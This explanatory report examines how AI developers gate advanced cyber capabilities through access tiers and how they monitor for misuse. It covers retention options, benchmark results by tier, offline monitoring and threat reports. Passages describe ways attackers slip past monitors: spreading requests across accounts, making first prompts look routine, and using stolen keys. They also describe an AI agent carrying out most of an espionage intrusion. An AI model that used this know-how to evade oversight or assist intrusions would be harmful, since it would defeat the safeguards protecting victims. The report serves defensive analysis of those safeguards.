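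Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's prediction that data retention would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a risk to its business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and said in August that it could safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

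### Differences between cloud platforms

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider, which may itself hold the retained data, so the conditions for the CVP depend on the platform. The last column covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's system that lets customers store the data themselves.

| Platform | Who handles retained data by default | Extra step for CVP | EFS public beta |
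|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | None | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Link the AWS account | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Get a retention exemption; EFS customers to follow | Available, run by Amazon |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Google | Turn on data sharing with Anthropic | Available, run by Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Link the Azure subscription | Not yet available |

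Anthropic limited the program on Bedrock because Bedrock didn't support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default. Oddly, this meant that only customers exempt from retention could join through Bedrock. EFS should fix this, since it doesn't need Anthropic's reviewers. A beta reached Bedrock in November, but Anthropic's program page still describes access for EFS customers there as a future step.

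On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, retained data normally stays with Google, but a CVP customer has to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each project, model and location. A hospital that chose Google so that only Google would hold its data has to decide whether fewer blocked requests are worth sharing that data with Anthropic.

### Monitoring without the developer holding the data

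#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced EFS in September and opened a public beta to eligible organizations on 23 November. Records of the customer's use go to storage in the customer's own cloud account instead of to Anthropic. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reported that the records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, in a sealed form that the customer's own staff can't read directly.

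The 30-day requirement still applies to the stored records. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that the customer's security team can collect from storage or through an API. The alert contains no prompts or answers. Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data.

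The customer's staff then have to decide whether the alert is real. If they can't read the sealed records, they will need their own logs to find out what happened. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people for this, but the ten-person testing firm may have to take a tester off paid work.

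EFS should work well against a stolen account, because the customer wants to catch the thief and has useful context, such as which employee was on holiday that week. It is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the firm is selling access, the detailed alert goes to the people selling it. Anthropic would know that something was wrong, but without seeing the conversations it would find it harder to tell a crime from a false alarm.

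EFS doesn't cover uploaded files or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, and Anthropic refuses new batch jobs under it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider charges for storage.

#### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and uses these to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can choose to share the relevant content in an appeal.

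Private Safety Processing is now available to approved customers, and OpenAI lists it among its data options with a setup guide. OpenAI requires it for GPT-6 Cyber in projects with zero retention. Customers must provide the storage and meet additional technical requirements. OpenAI also offers a version that uses its own storage, as a fallback when it has withdrawn zero retention from a customer. No person reviews the content in that version unless the law requires it.

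If OpenAI blocks the testing firm by mistake, the firm may have to show OpenAI the confidential material that it chose zero retention to protect in order to prove that an exploit was part of an authorized test. It could remove the hospital's name and network details first, but each removal would weaken the evidence. A contract between the firm and the hospital could settle in advance what the firm may disclose.

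## How much do the tiers change what a model will do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published results comparing different access levels on the same tasks. In both cases, access for offensive work greatly increases how much help the model gives. Access for defensive work adds little on the most aggressive tasks, but OpenAI's later results show that it adds a lot for the small exploits defenders use to check whether a flaw is real.

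### Anthropic's simulated break-ins

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 with Defense Access on CyScenarioBench, making 50 attempts per access level. The security company Irregular built the benchmark and describes how it makes the challenges in *CyScenarioBench*. Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which map the steps open to an attacker and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated network with working websites, monitoring tools that react to an intruder, and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model has to find a password in a meeting recording. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize the answers.

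Help Net Security reported the results for three access levels. The last column gives the range of true success rates that would fit each result reasonably well.

| Access level | Blocked attempts | Successful attempts | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| Defense | 46, at some point | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 | 68% | 54–79% |

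The low score under Defense Access is mostly what Anthropic intended, because these challenges are attacks and that tier is for defensive work. But the total of 46 "blocked at some point" includes any block, whether the classifiers stop the model at the first prompt or after it has stolen a password and reached a second machine. A block at the first prompt gives the attacker nothing, but a later block may come when the attacker already has something useful.

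All four attempts that went unblocked under Defense Access succeeded. With so few, this could easily be luck, or they may have been short challenges that gave the classifiers few chances to intervene.

Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That figure must come from a separate run or a different way of averaging, because 67.6% of 50 attempts is 33.8, which isn't a whole number of successes. It is still close enough to 68% to suggest that the Red Team safeguards had little or no effect on the model's success rate on these challenges. ETV Bharat treats the unrestricted result as the score for Specialized Access, which overstates what it shows, since Anthropic keeps some prohibitions in every tier. The benchmark also wasn't designed around the power grids and flight systems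 that Specialized Access is for.

The results show that Anthropic can set its classifiers to treat the tiers very differently. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders, but on their own they are not enough to support that conclusion. Under Red Team Access, the classifiers stopped nothing in 50 attempted break-ins, so that tier's safety depends on vetting, account security and monitoring, none of which the benchmark tests.

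#### How certain are the percentages?

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This method works better for small samples than the standard formula, which would give a range of 0% to 0% for the customers without approval.

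Even so, the intervals are too narrow. The formula assumes 50 independent attempts, but Anthropic repeated the same ten challenges. If Opus 5.5 can solve a challenge, it will probably solve it several times, so the repeats add little information about how it would do on a new one.

If we pessimistically count each challenge only once, so that *n* is 10, and keep the same success rates, the intervals become 38% to 88% for Red Team Access and 1% to 38% for Defense Access. These intervals only just touch, so the gap between the two tiers is very unlikely to be due to chance.

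The gap between Defense Access and no approval is much less certain. If both settings were equally permissive, all four successes would fall in the same setting by chance about 12% of the time, even with 50 independent attempts in each. Defense Access probably lets a few more attacks through, because some attempts at least got past the first prompt, but four successes are weak evidence of how many.

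#### Choosing a tier or a model

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organizations. For a penetration tester, getting Red Team Access matters far more than choosing among these three models.

The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, with a note that each company's scores come from different tasks. The scores are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the companies.

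### OpenAI's completion rate

OpenAI's test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model responds to requests for exploit chains, ways around a login, privilege escalation and other advanced work. OpenAI published four results in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
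| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In one example, the prompt is a request for a Mac program that gets around the protections on Apple's Keychain password store and decrypts the cookies that keep a Chrome user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, even though it was already a Daybreak Red model.

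Relaxing the outer filter through Daybreak Blue while leaving GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals in place raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, equivalent to one more completed request in every 200. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests it used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or tell whether the increase is real.

The small step doesn't mean the filter is weak. If the model will answer only 2% of the requests, the completion rate can't go above 2%, however many of the others the filter would have caught. To measure the filter, OpenAI would have to test it on requests the model doesn't refuse.

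The large increase came from switching to a model with different training. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes this as a change in compliance, not raw intelligence. That is mostly right, because the test measures whether the model does what the user asks, not whether the resulting exploits would work against a real target. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days and build exploit chains, so more than its willingness changed.

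The extra training helped GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tasks but not others. It beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. It did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, apparently because some of its reports were too short. On the harder ExploitBench, which involves flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Daybreak Blue did best under the standard limit of 300 turns.

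With the same access in both cases, Sol refused 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests but was better than the specialist model at building browser exploits. Its refusals must depend heavily on what the user asks for and how. OpenAI says Sol still refuses penetration tests of live production systems under Daybreak Blue, for example. A benchmark that supplies a known bug and an isolated target probably looks much more like research.

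### Where Daybreak Blue makes a difference

OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that Daybreak Blue approval is more useful than the August figures suggest. Those figures alone could make approval look nearly worthless, but the September results cover tasks closer to what defenders do.

| Model and task | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% |
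| GPT-6 Astra, proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, red teaming | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, red teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed 100% of the tasks in vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching. Astra still completed only 3.5% of the requests in the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate test.

The outer filter clearly did most of the blocking for proof-of-concept exploits. Sol completed 90% of these tasks with Daybreak Blue and 5% without it. If Blue removed the filter's effect entirely, the filter had been stopping about 17 of every 18 exploits the model would otherwise have written. For the advanced requests, trained refusals did most of the blocking, so relaxing the filter had very little effect.

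The red-teaming scores are surprisingly high for a defensive tier. When OpenAI ran the test, Blue allowed much of the work of simulating an attack, but not the requests OpenAI considered most dangerous. This suggests that the boundary between Blue and Red, at least at that time, wasn't simply between defence and offence.

The Astra results no longer describe what most Blue customers get, because Blue alone no longer loosens Astra's safeguards. If the September figures still hold, Astra would probably complete about 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks for a lone researcher with Blue, rather than 92%. That researcher would probably get more help from GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model for which Blue still reduces refusals.

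Anthropic, by contrast, used Opus 5.5 throughout and changed the safeguards, and the success rate rose from zero to 68%. On these challenges, Opus 5.5 mostly complied with requests to attack once the classifiers allowed them. Someone who gets past Anthropic's classifiers may therefore face few other obstacles, whereas tricking OpenAI's filter with an advanced request still leaves Sol's own refusals to overcome. However, the companies used different tasks, so a fair comparison would need the same prompts for both models. Opus 5.5 might also refuse more often if a request looked less like an exercise.

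### Tests by outside organizations

Irregular tested Astra before its release and found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, compared with six for Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. On another Irregular benchmark, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets.

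These tests help explain why a developer would want strict access controls, but they measure the model's capability, not the effect of an access tier. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks and defence. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports those tests alongside its other capability evaluations.

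The tier-by-tier figures therefore come from companies that sell the access and want customers and governments to trust their safeguards. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and OpenAI's 2.0% is unflattering to its own defensive tier. But an outside organization could run identical tasks at every tier, using prompts the developer hasn't seen. SecureBio has already run biology tests on Astra with its safeguards on, so there is no obvious practical obstacle to doing the same for cybersecurity.

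### Attackers who try again

An attacker can try again after a failed attempt. If each attempt under Defense Access had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The chance for a particular attack could be much lower, since the four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges. Repeated blocks would also give the developer a reason to look at the account.

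The classifiers blocked all 50 unapproved attempts at the first prompt, which shows that they could recognize attack scenarios as the benchmark presents them. But a competent criminal would try to make the first prompt look like routine administration. OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes users who combine individually acceptable steps across sessions, accounts and products, which a test of single attempts by one model barely covers. Irregular acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several AI agents working together, and that a simulated network can't reproduce all the complexity of a real one.

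### Blocks on legitimate work

Neither company's results show how often approved customers run into mistaken blocks. For Defense Access, Anthropic would have to publish a test that counts interruptions during work with malware samples, incident logs and suspected vulnerabilities. Its CyScenarioBench result doesn't measure this, because a classifier could block every attack in the benchmark and also half of an analyst's ordinary work. Anthropic warns approved customers that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

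OpenAI's perfect scores on vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching are more useful here because Daybreak Blue customers do this work. But OpenAI chose the tasks, and real requests are messier. An analyst may paste in a criminal's chat logs along with the code, or word a request so that it sounds much worse than it is.

The best evidence is for Red Team customers, with no blocks in 50 attempts in Anthropic's test. That result is still compatible with a true block rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, a firm running 200 similar jobs a month would have about 14 of them interrupted.

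## How does a developer detect misuse across many requests?

Under Red Team Access, Anthropic's classifiers let through all 50 attempts at a simulated break-in. If an approved tester turns dishonest, the developer therefore has to detect it from the tester's usage over time. Suppose the hospital's penetration tester asks for an exploit for the file-transfer server on Monday, a way to list the other machines on the network on Tuesday, and a script to compress a large folder and upload it on Wednesday. Each request is routine for the job, but a thief who had taken over the tester's account might ask for the same three things.

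Offline monitoring, the analysis of stored usage, can compare an account's requests with each other and with everything else the developer knows about the account. It is slower than real-time classifiers and depends on retained records, but it can use much more information.

### What a single request leaves out

The rest of the conversation often makes the purpose of a request clear. A request for help reading a server's configuration file is ordinary on its own, but it suggests misuse if the user mentions five messages later that the server belongs to a company that fired them. OpenAI tests its models on similar conversations about violence and self-harm, in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent.

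An account's history can also provide evidence of misuse. One request to combine several weaknesses into an attack may come from curiosity, but OpenAI may act against an account that is repeatedly used for such requests, even though the task is dual-use. If an account has been used to answer customer-service questions for a year and requests for help with stealing passwords suddenly start coming from it, its key may have been stolen.

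Links between accounts can show that apparently separate users are working together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news websites that looked independent. Investigators found that the sites shared infrastructure and traced them all to a single Claude account belonging to an advertising agency in France.

For customers in a trusted-access programme, the developer can also compare observed work with declared work. A firm that got Defense Access to investigate incidents shouldn't be scanning thousands of unrelated companies. Customers without approval have usually declared nothing, so this check works best on approved customers, where it's needed most because their safeguards are the loosest. A mismatch can be innocent, because testing firms win new kinds of contract and don't always update their declarations.

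These signals can also produce false positives. Students at one university may share a network and a set of homework questions, and a monitor could mistake them for a coordinated group.

### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's process begins with flags from its automated monitors. For GPT-5.6, it also introduced automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. If an account reaches a defined risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The thresholds differ between products, and OpenAI expects to keep changing them.

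A reviewer mostly decides whether an account broke the rules. An investigator asks wider questions, such as who is behind the account, which other accounts they use and who the victims are. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team for these investigations. In its work on influence operations, the team checks what it sees on Claude against public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms, because it can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude.

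Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may then:

- monitor the account more closely
- block more of its requests
- prompt the user to apply for trusted access
- cut off the most advanced cyber capabilities
- suspend or ban the account

The prompt to apply works as a mild warning and is a sensible response to someone who looks like an unregistered penetration tester. OpenAI reserves suspensions and bans for cases of higher concern.

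Developers also report some cases to outsiders. After banning accounts that it connected to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims. Telling victims matters because attackers who lose access to the model may still have the stolen passwords, and a victim can't change those passwords without knowing about the theft.

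#### Stricter treatment for higher-risk accounts

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added an option short of a ban with GPT-6 Astra. It can switch on the model's stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It also expanded the context that its monitoring systems consider for these users, so that the systems can catch abuse visible only across a longer stretch of activity.

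Reading more context for every customer would presumably take more computing power and intrude on more people's privacy, so it makes sense to do it only where there is some reason for suspicion. But a mistaken risk rating can reinforce itself. An honest researcher who is put in the high-risk group gets more refusals, rephrases the requests to get work done, and may then look like someone probing the safeguards.

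Many API customers are companies with thousands of users. If one user of a coding app is an attacker, banning the app's account would cut off all its other users. OpenAI therefore lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, and can act against that user alone. The identifier is optional, but a company that omits it runs a greater risk of losing service because of one user's misuse.

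#### Appeals

OpenAI's terms of use let customers appeal a suspension through its support team, and Anthropic has a form for people whose accounts it has disabled. A customer who lost dual-use help but kept the account can instead apply for Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. An appeal can correct this only if the customer has new evidence. The hospital's testing firm can produce a contract that names the servers and dates. A hobbyist who was studying an old exploit has no such document and may not know which of several hundred requests triggered the flag.

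### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can reach a strong conclusion from requests that individually show almost nothing. In an invented example, 1 account belongs to an attacker for every 10,000 that belong to honest customers. Attackers are 1.5 times as likely as honest customers to make a certain kind of request. By Bayes' rule, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* independent requests:

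odds of an attacker = (1 / 10,000) × 1.5ⁿ

The odds are even when 1.5ⁿ = 10,000, which gives *n* = ln(10,000) / ln(1.5) ≈ 22.7. The account therefore passes even odds at its 23rd request.

| Requests of this kind | Odds of an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 to 173 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 23 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 34 | 97 to 1 | 99% |

After 20 requests, the account still probably belongs to an honest customer, but after 34 it almost certainly doesn't. Even odds of misuse are a good reason to have a person review the account, but not to ban it, because nearly half of the accounts at that point belong to honest customers.

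The calculation must also include evidence of innocence. Suppose the account also makes requests that honest customers are 1.5 times as likely to make as malicious ones, such as asking for help writing up findings for a client. Each of these cancels one suspicious request. A monitor that counted only suspicious requests would eventually flag every busy penetration tester, because testers make many of them.

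#### Requests that aren't independent

Multiplying the odds is valid only if each request adds new information. Suppose an honest tester makes 25 of the suspicious requests across five jobs, with five requests in each. After the first request in a job, the other four are what anyone doing that job would ask next, so they add little new information.

Treating all 25 requests as independent gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a 72% chance, that the tester is an attacker. Counting one request per job gives odds of 1 to 1,317, or less than 0.1%. The results differ only because the calculations make different assumptions about how the same requests are related. AI agents make this problem worse because they may retry a failed step dozens of times, and a monitor could mistake retries caused by a single bug for an attack campaign.

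#### Requests spread over many accounts

The example also assumes that one account makes all the requests. If the same person spreads 24 requests evenly across six accounts, each account's four requests raise its odds to only about 1 in 2,000, so none of the accounts would stand out. If the developer works out that one person controls all six, the combined odds are 1.7 to 1.

Real activity can be spread just as thinly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported on an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is copying rather than hacking. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fit the pattern, from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July 2026 and jumped on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July. The jump may well have made the activity easier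 to notice, although OpenAI's published dates don't establish that.

Linking accounts therefore matters at least as much as judging requests. But if a developer wrongly links the accounts of six honest people, their slightly suspicious requests together look like the work of one very suspicious person.

### Clio and what followed

In December 2024, before either company had access tiers for security work, Anthropic published a paper on Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. Claude summarized each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software grouped similar summaries, and Claude wrote a title and description for each group. Clio dropped groups that came from too few people and arranged the rest from broad topics down to narrow ones for staff to browse.

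Anthropic ran Clio on one million conversations from its free and Pro plans, and also used it to look for abuse. In one case, Clio found a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. Their coordination broke the rules even though no individual conversation did. Anthropic didn't let Clio's results trigger penalties automatically, because a group of conversations could look like abuse and turn out to be harmless.

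Clio was good at finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It was much less suited to finding a lone attacker, because it protected privacy by dropping small groups, which tended to exclude anyone acting alone. From February 2025, Anthropic used Clio for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work. The company went back to examining individual accounts to study hackers.

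Clio protected privacy by showing staff patterns of use without identifying individuals. Two newer systems, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, identify the customer but hide the content of the conversations. Software examines the conversations, and the developer receives only a limited alert.

### 832 banned accounts

The largest published sample of hacking assisted by Claude comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the activity on these accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue sorts attacks into 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them.

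Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, but doesn't say how many came from each or how long each account was active before the ban. For every account, the researchers summarized what the user did, then matched the actions in the summary to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

Most of the activity was preparation. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

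#### Which accounts were the most dangerous?

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any part is zero. An attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero, even though this is when a developer would most like to step in. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

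Several obvious warning signs were weakly related to an account's risk score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply techniques that an attacker doesn't know, so a long list of techniques no longer indicates an expert. Risk scores also differed little by product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was used by 80% of the accounts, and users of the chat interface or the API had similar scores.

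Lateral movement was the best single marker. The 54 accounts that used it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap is probably due to the scoring method, which heavily weights this kind of hands-on work inside a network.

A developer has to be careful about turning these results into a detector. All 832 accounts belonged to people whom Anthropic had already judged to be malicious, so the study has no honest security professionals to compare them with. Penetration testers also move between machines. If 6.5% of legitimate testers asked for help with lateral movement too, the request wouldn't distinguish the two groups. The likelihood ratio in the Bayesian example requires the rate in both groups, and the mapping provides only the rate among malicious accounts.

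#### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The use of Claude also shifted from getting into systems towards working inside them. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The sampling could also have contributed, because they included only accounts with enough detail to map. If Anthropic got better at documenting serious cases during the year, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if the attackers had stayed the same. The shift towards work inside networks is some evidence that behaviour did change. But a larger share of risky accounts among those Anthropic banned doesn't show how many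 attackers there were or whether their number grew.

### An espionage campaign run by an AI agent

The highest possible score, 100, went to a group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025 and described as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools. According to Anthropic's original report, the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

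Anthropic said that it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. Those ten days don't include the time the group spent using Claude before anyone noticed.

The group used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. A monitor that ranked accounts by the number of techniques would therefore have placed those low-risk accounts above this group. The group stood out because the AI linked the stages of an attack and decided for itself what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this, and Anthropic has been discussing additions with MITRE.

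In response, Anthropic expanded its classifiers to cover the techniques associated with high scores and began developing signals for long chains of autonomous action. These signals will need careful tuning because honest customers also use agents that run tools, make decisions and work for hours without supervision, and both companies encourage them to. The signals are useful only alongside other evidence, such as whose machines the agent is working on.

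### The newest threat reports

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical of misuse. The table lists the main hacking cases.

| Who was behind it | Known reach | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted | No total given |
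| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | One break-in exposed data from about 200 companies | About three weeks on one stolen API key |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organizations targeted | At least a month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in one campaign | About four days for that campaign |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | About a month, on stolen API keys |

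Anthropic doesn't reveal how it first noticed any of these cases. That is understandable, since the details would help future attackers, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the monitoring found the misuse early, late or by luck. Anthropic does say that it began investigating a Russian influence operation, run through a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group.

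The lone hacker kept operating for a month even though every request used someone else's key. When a key is stolen, the account's history, payment record and declared purpose all describe the victim. Customers can help because they are more likely than the developer to recognize usage that isn't theirs.

Some of the attacks were also fast. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a developer reviewed accounts once a day, an attack of that length would start and finish between reviews about 88% of the time. Offline monitoring is therefore better at ending a campaign than at preventing its first break-in, and it could have done a lot against the hacker who went on for a month.

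#### OpenAI

OpenAI's most recent reports are mainly about propaganda. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. In October, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, OpenAI banned further clusters from Russia and Iran but didn't disclose how many accounts they contained. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that named the front organization they were running.

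OpenAI's October 2025 cases are more informative about hacking, and in the two described here, some of the evidence came from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects another set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

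Outside evidence like this is valuable because it doesn't depend on how suspicious the prompts look, and developers need it because none of them sees everything. In February 2026, OpenAI warned that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each company might then see only a few harmless-looking requests, as with the six accounts, but no single company could link them. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do.

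#### Google

Google has a second source of information because it owns Mandiant, a company that organizations call in after a break-in. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. Mandiant can find traces of AI on a victim's network even if the attacker used another company's model or an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

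Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) gives an example from the September edition. Mandiant investigated a campaign that ran several AI agents on stolen infrastructure and could, according to Google, compromise thousands of credentials in six hours. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reported that Google's mid-November edition describes attackers using agents to compare software before and after a security update, work out what the update fixed, and build an exploit for anyone who hasn't installed it, such as a hospital that keeps delaying the patch.

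When misuse involves Gemini, Google can disable the account, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with accounts that misuse their models. For everything else Mandiant finds, the useful response is to help the victim and warn others.

### The attackers nobody caught

These reports cover only misuse that someone noticed. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. It points to the extra safeguards on those models, which may well be the reason. But it would also have found none if attackers had found the weaker models good enough, or if its monitoring had missed some attackers. Similarly, bans can rise because there are more attackers or because detection has improved.

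A developer can roughly estimate how many malicious accounts it misses by using a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. To use invented numbers, suppose automated flags find 600 malicious accounts in a year and outside tips find 50, of which 30 were already among the 600. The flags caught 60% of the accounts in the tips. If they caught 60% of all malicious accounts, there were about 1,000, and the two methods together missed about 380.

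The method assumes that automated flags and outside tips catch attackers independently, which they probably don't. Careless attackers are more likely both to trigger a flag and to attract a tip, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate of the total too low. A developer could still give outsiders a starting point for an estimate by publishing how many of its cases came from automated flags, from outside tips and from both. Anthropic's sample of 832 accounts mixes cases from automated detection and the company's own investigations without separating them, so outsiders can't attempt the calculation.

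## How is a high-capability model released in stages?

In a staged release, the developer opens the model to increasingly large groups, with checks between stages. Starting with customers the developer already trusts makes sense for a much stronger model, because offline monitoring may catch an attacker only after the first break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI both staged releases this way in 2026. They mostly explained who got access first and why, but were much vaguer about what had to happen before everyone else got it.

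### What a developer can learn from a small group

Early access gives defenders a head start. A company that makes hospital software might search its code with a new model in April and fix a flaw before criminals get a similar model in the autumn. Meanwhile, the model's developer learns how it performs on real code and which legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupt.

A group of trusted partners provides little evidence about attackers, because the developer has tried to keep attackers out of the group. The developer has to get that evidence by having testers try to bypass the safeguards (red-teaming) or by trying the safeguards in public on a weaker model.

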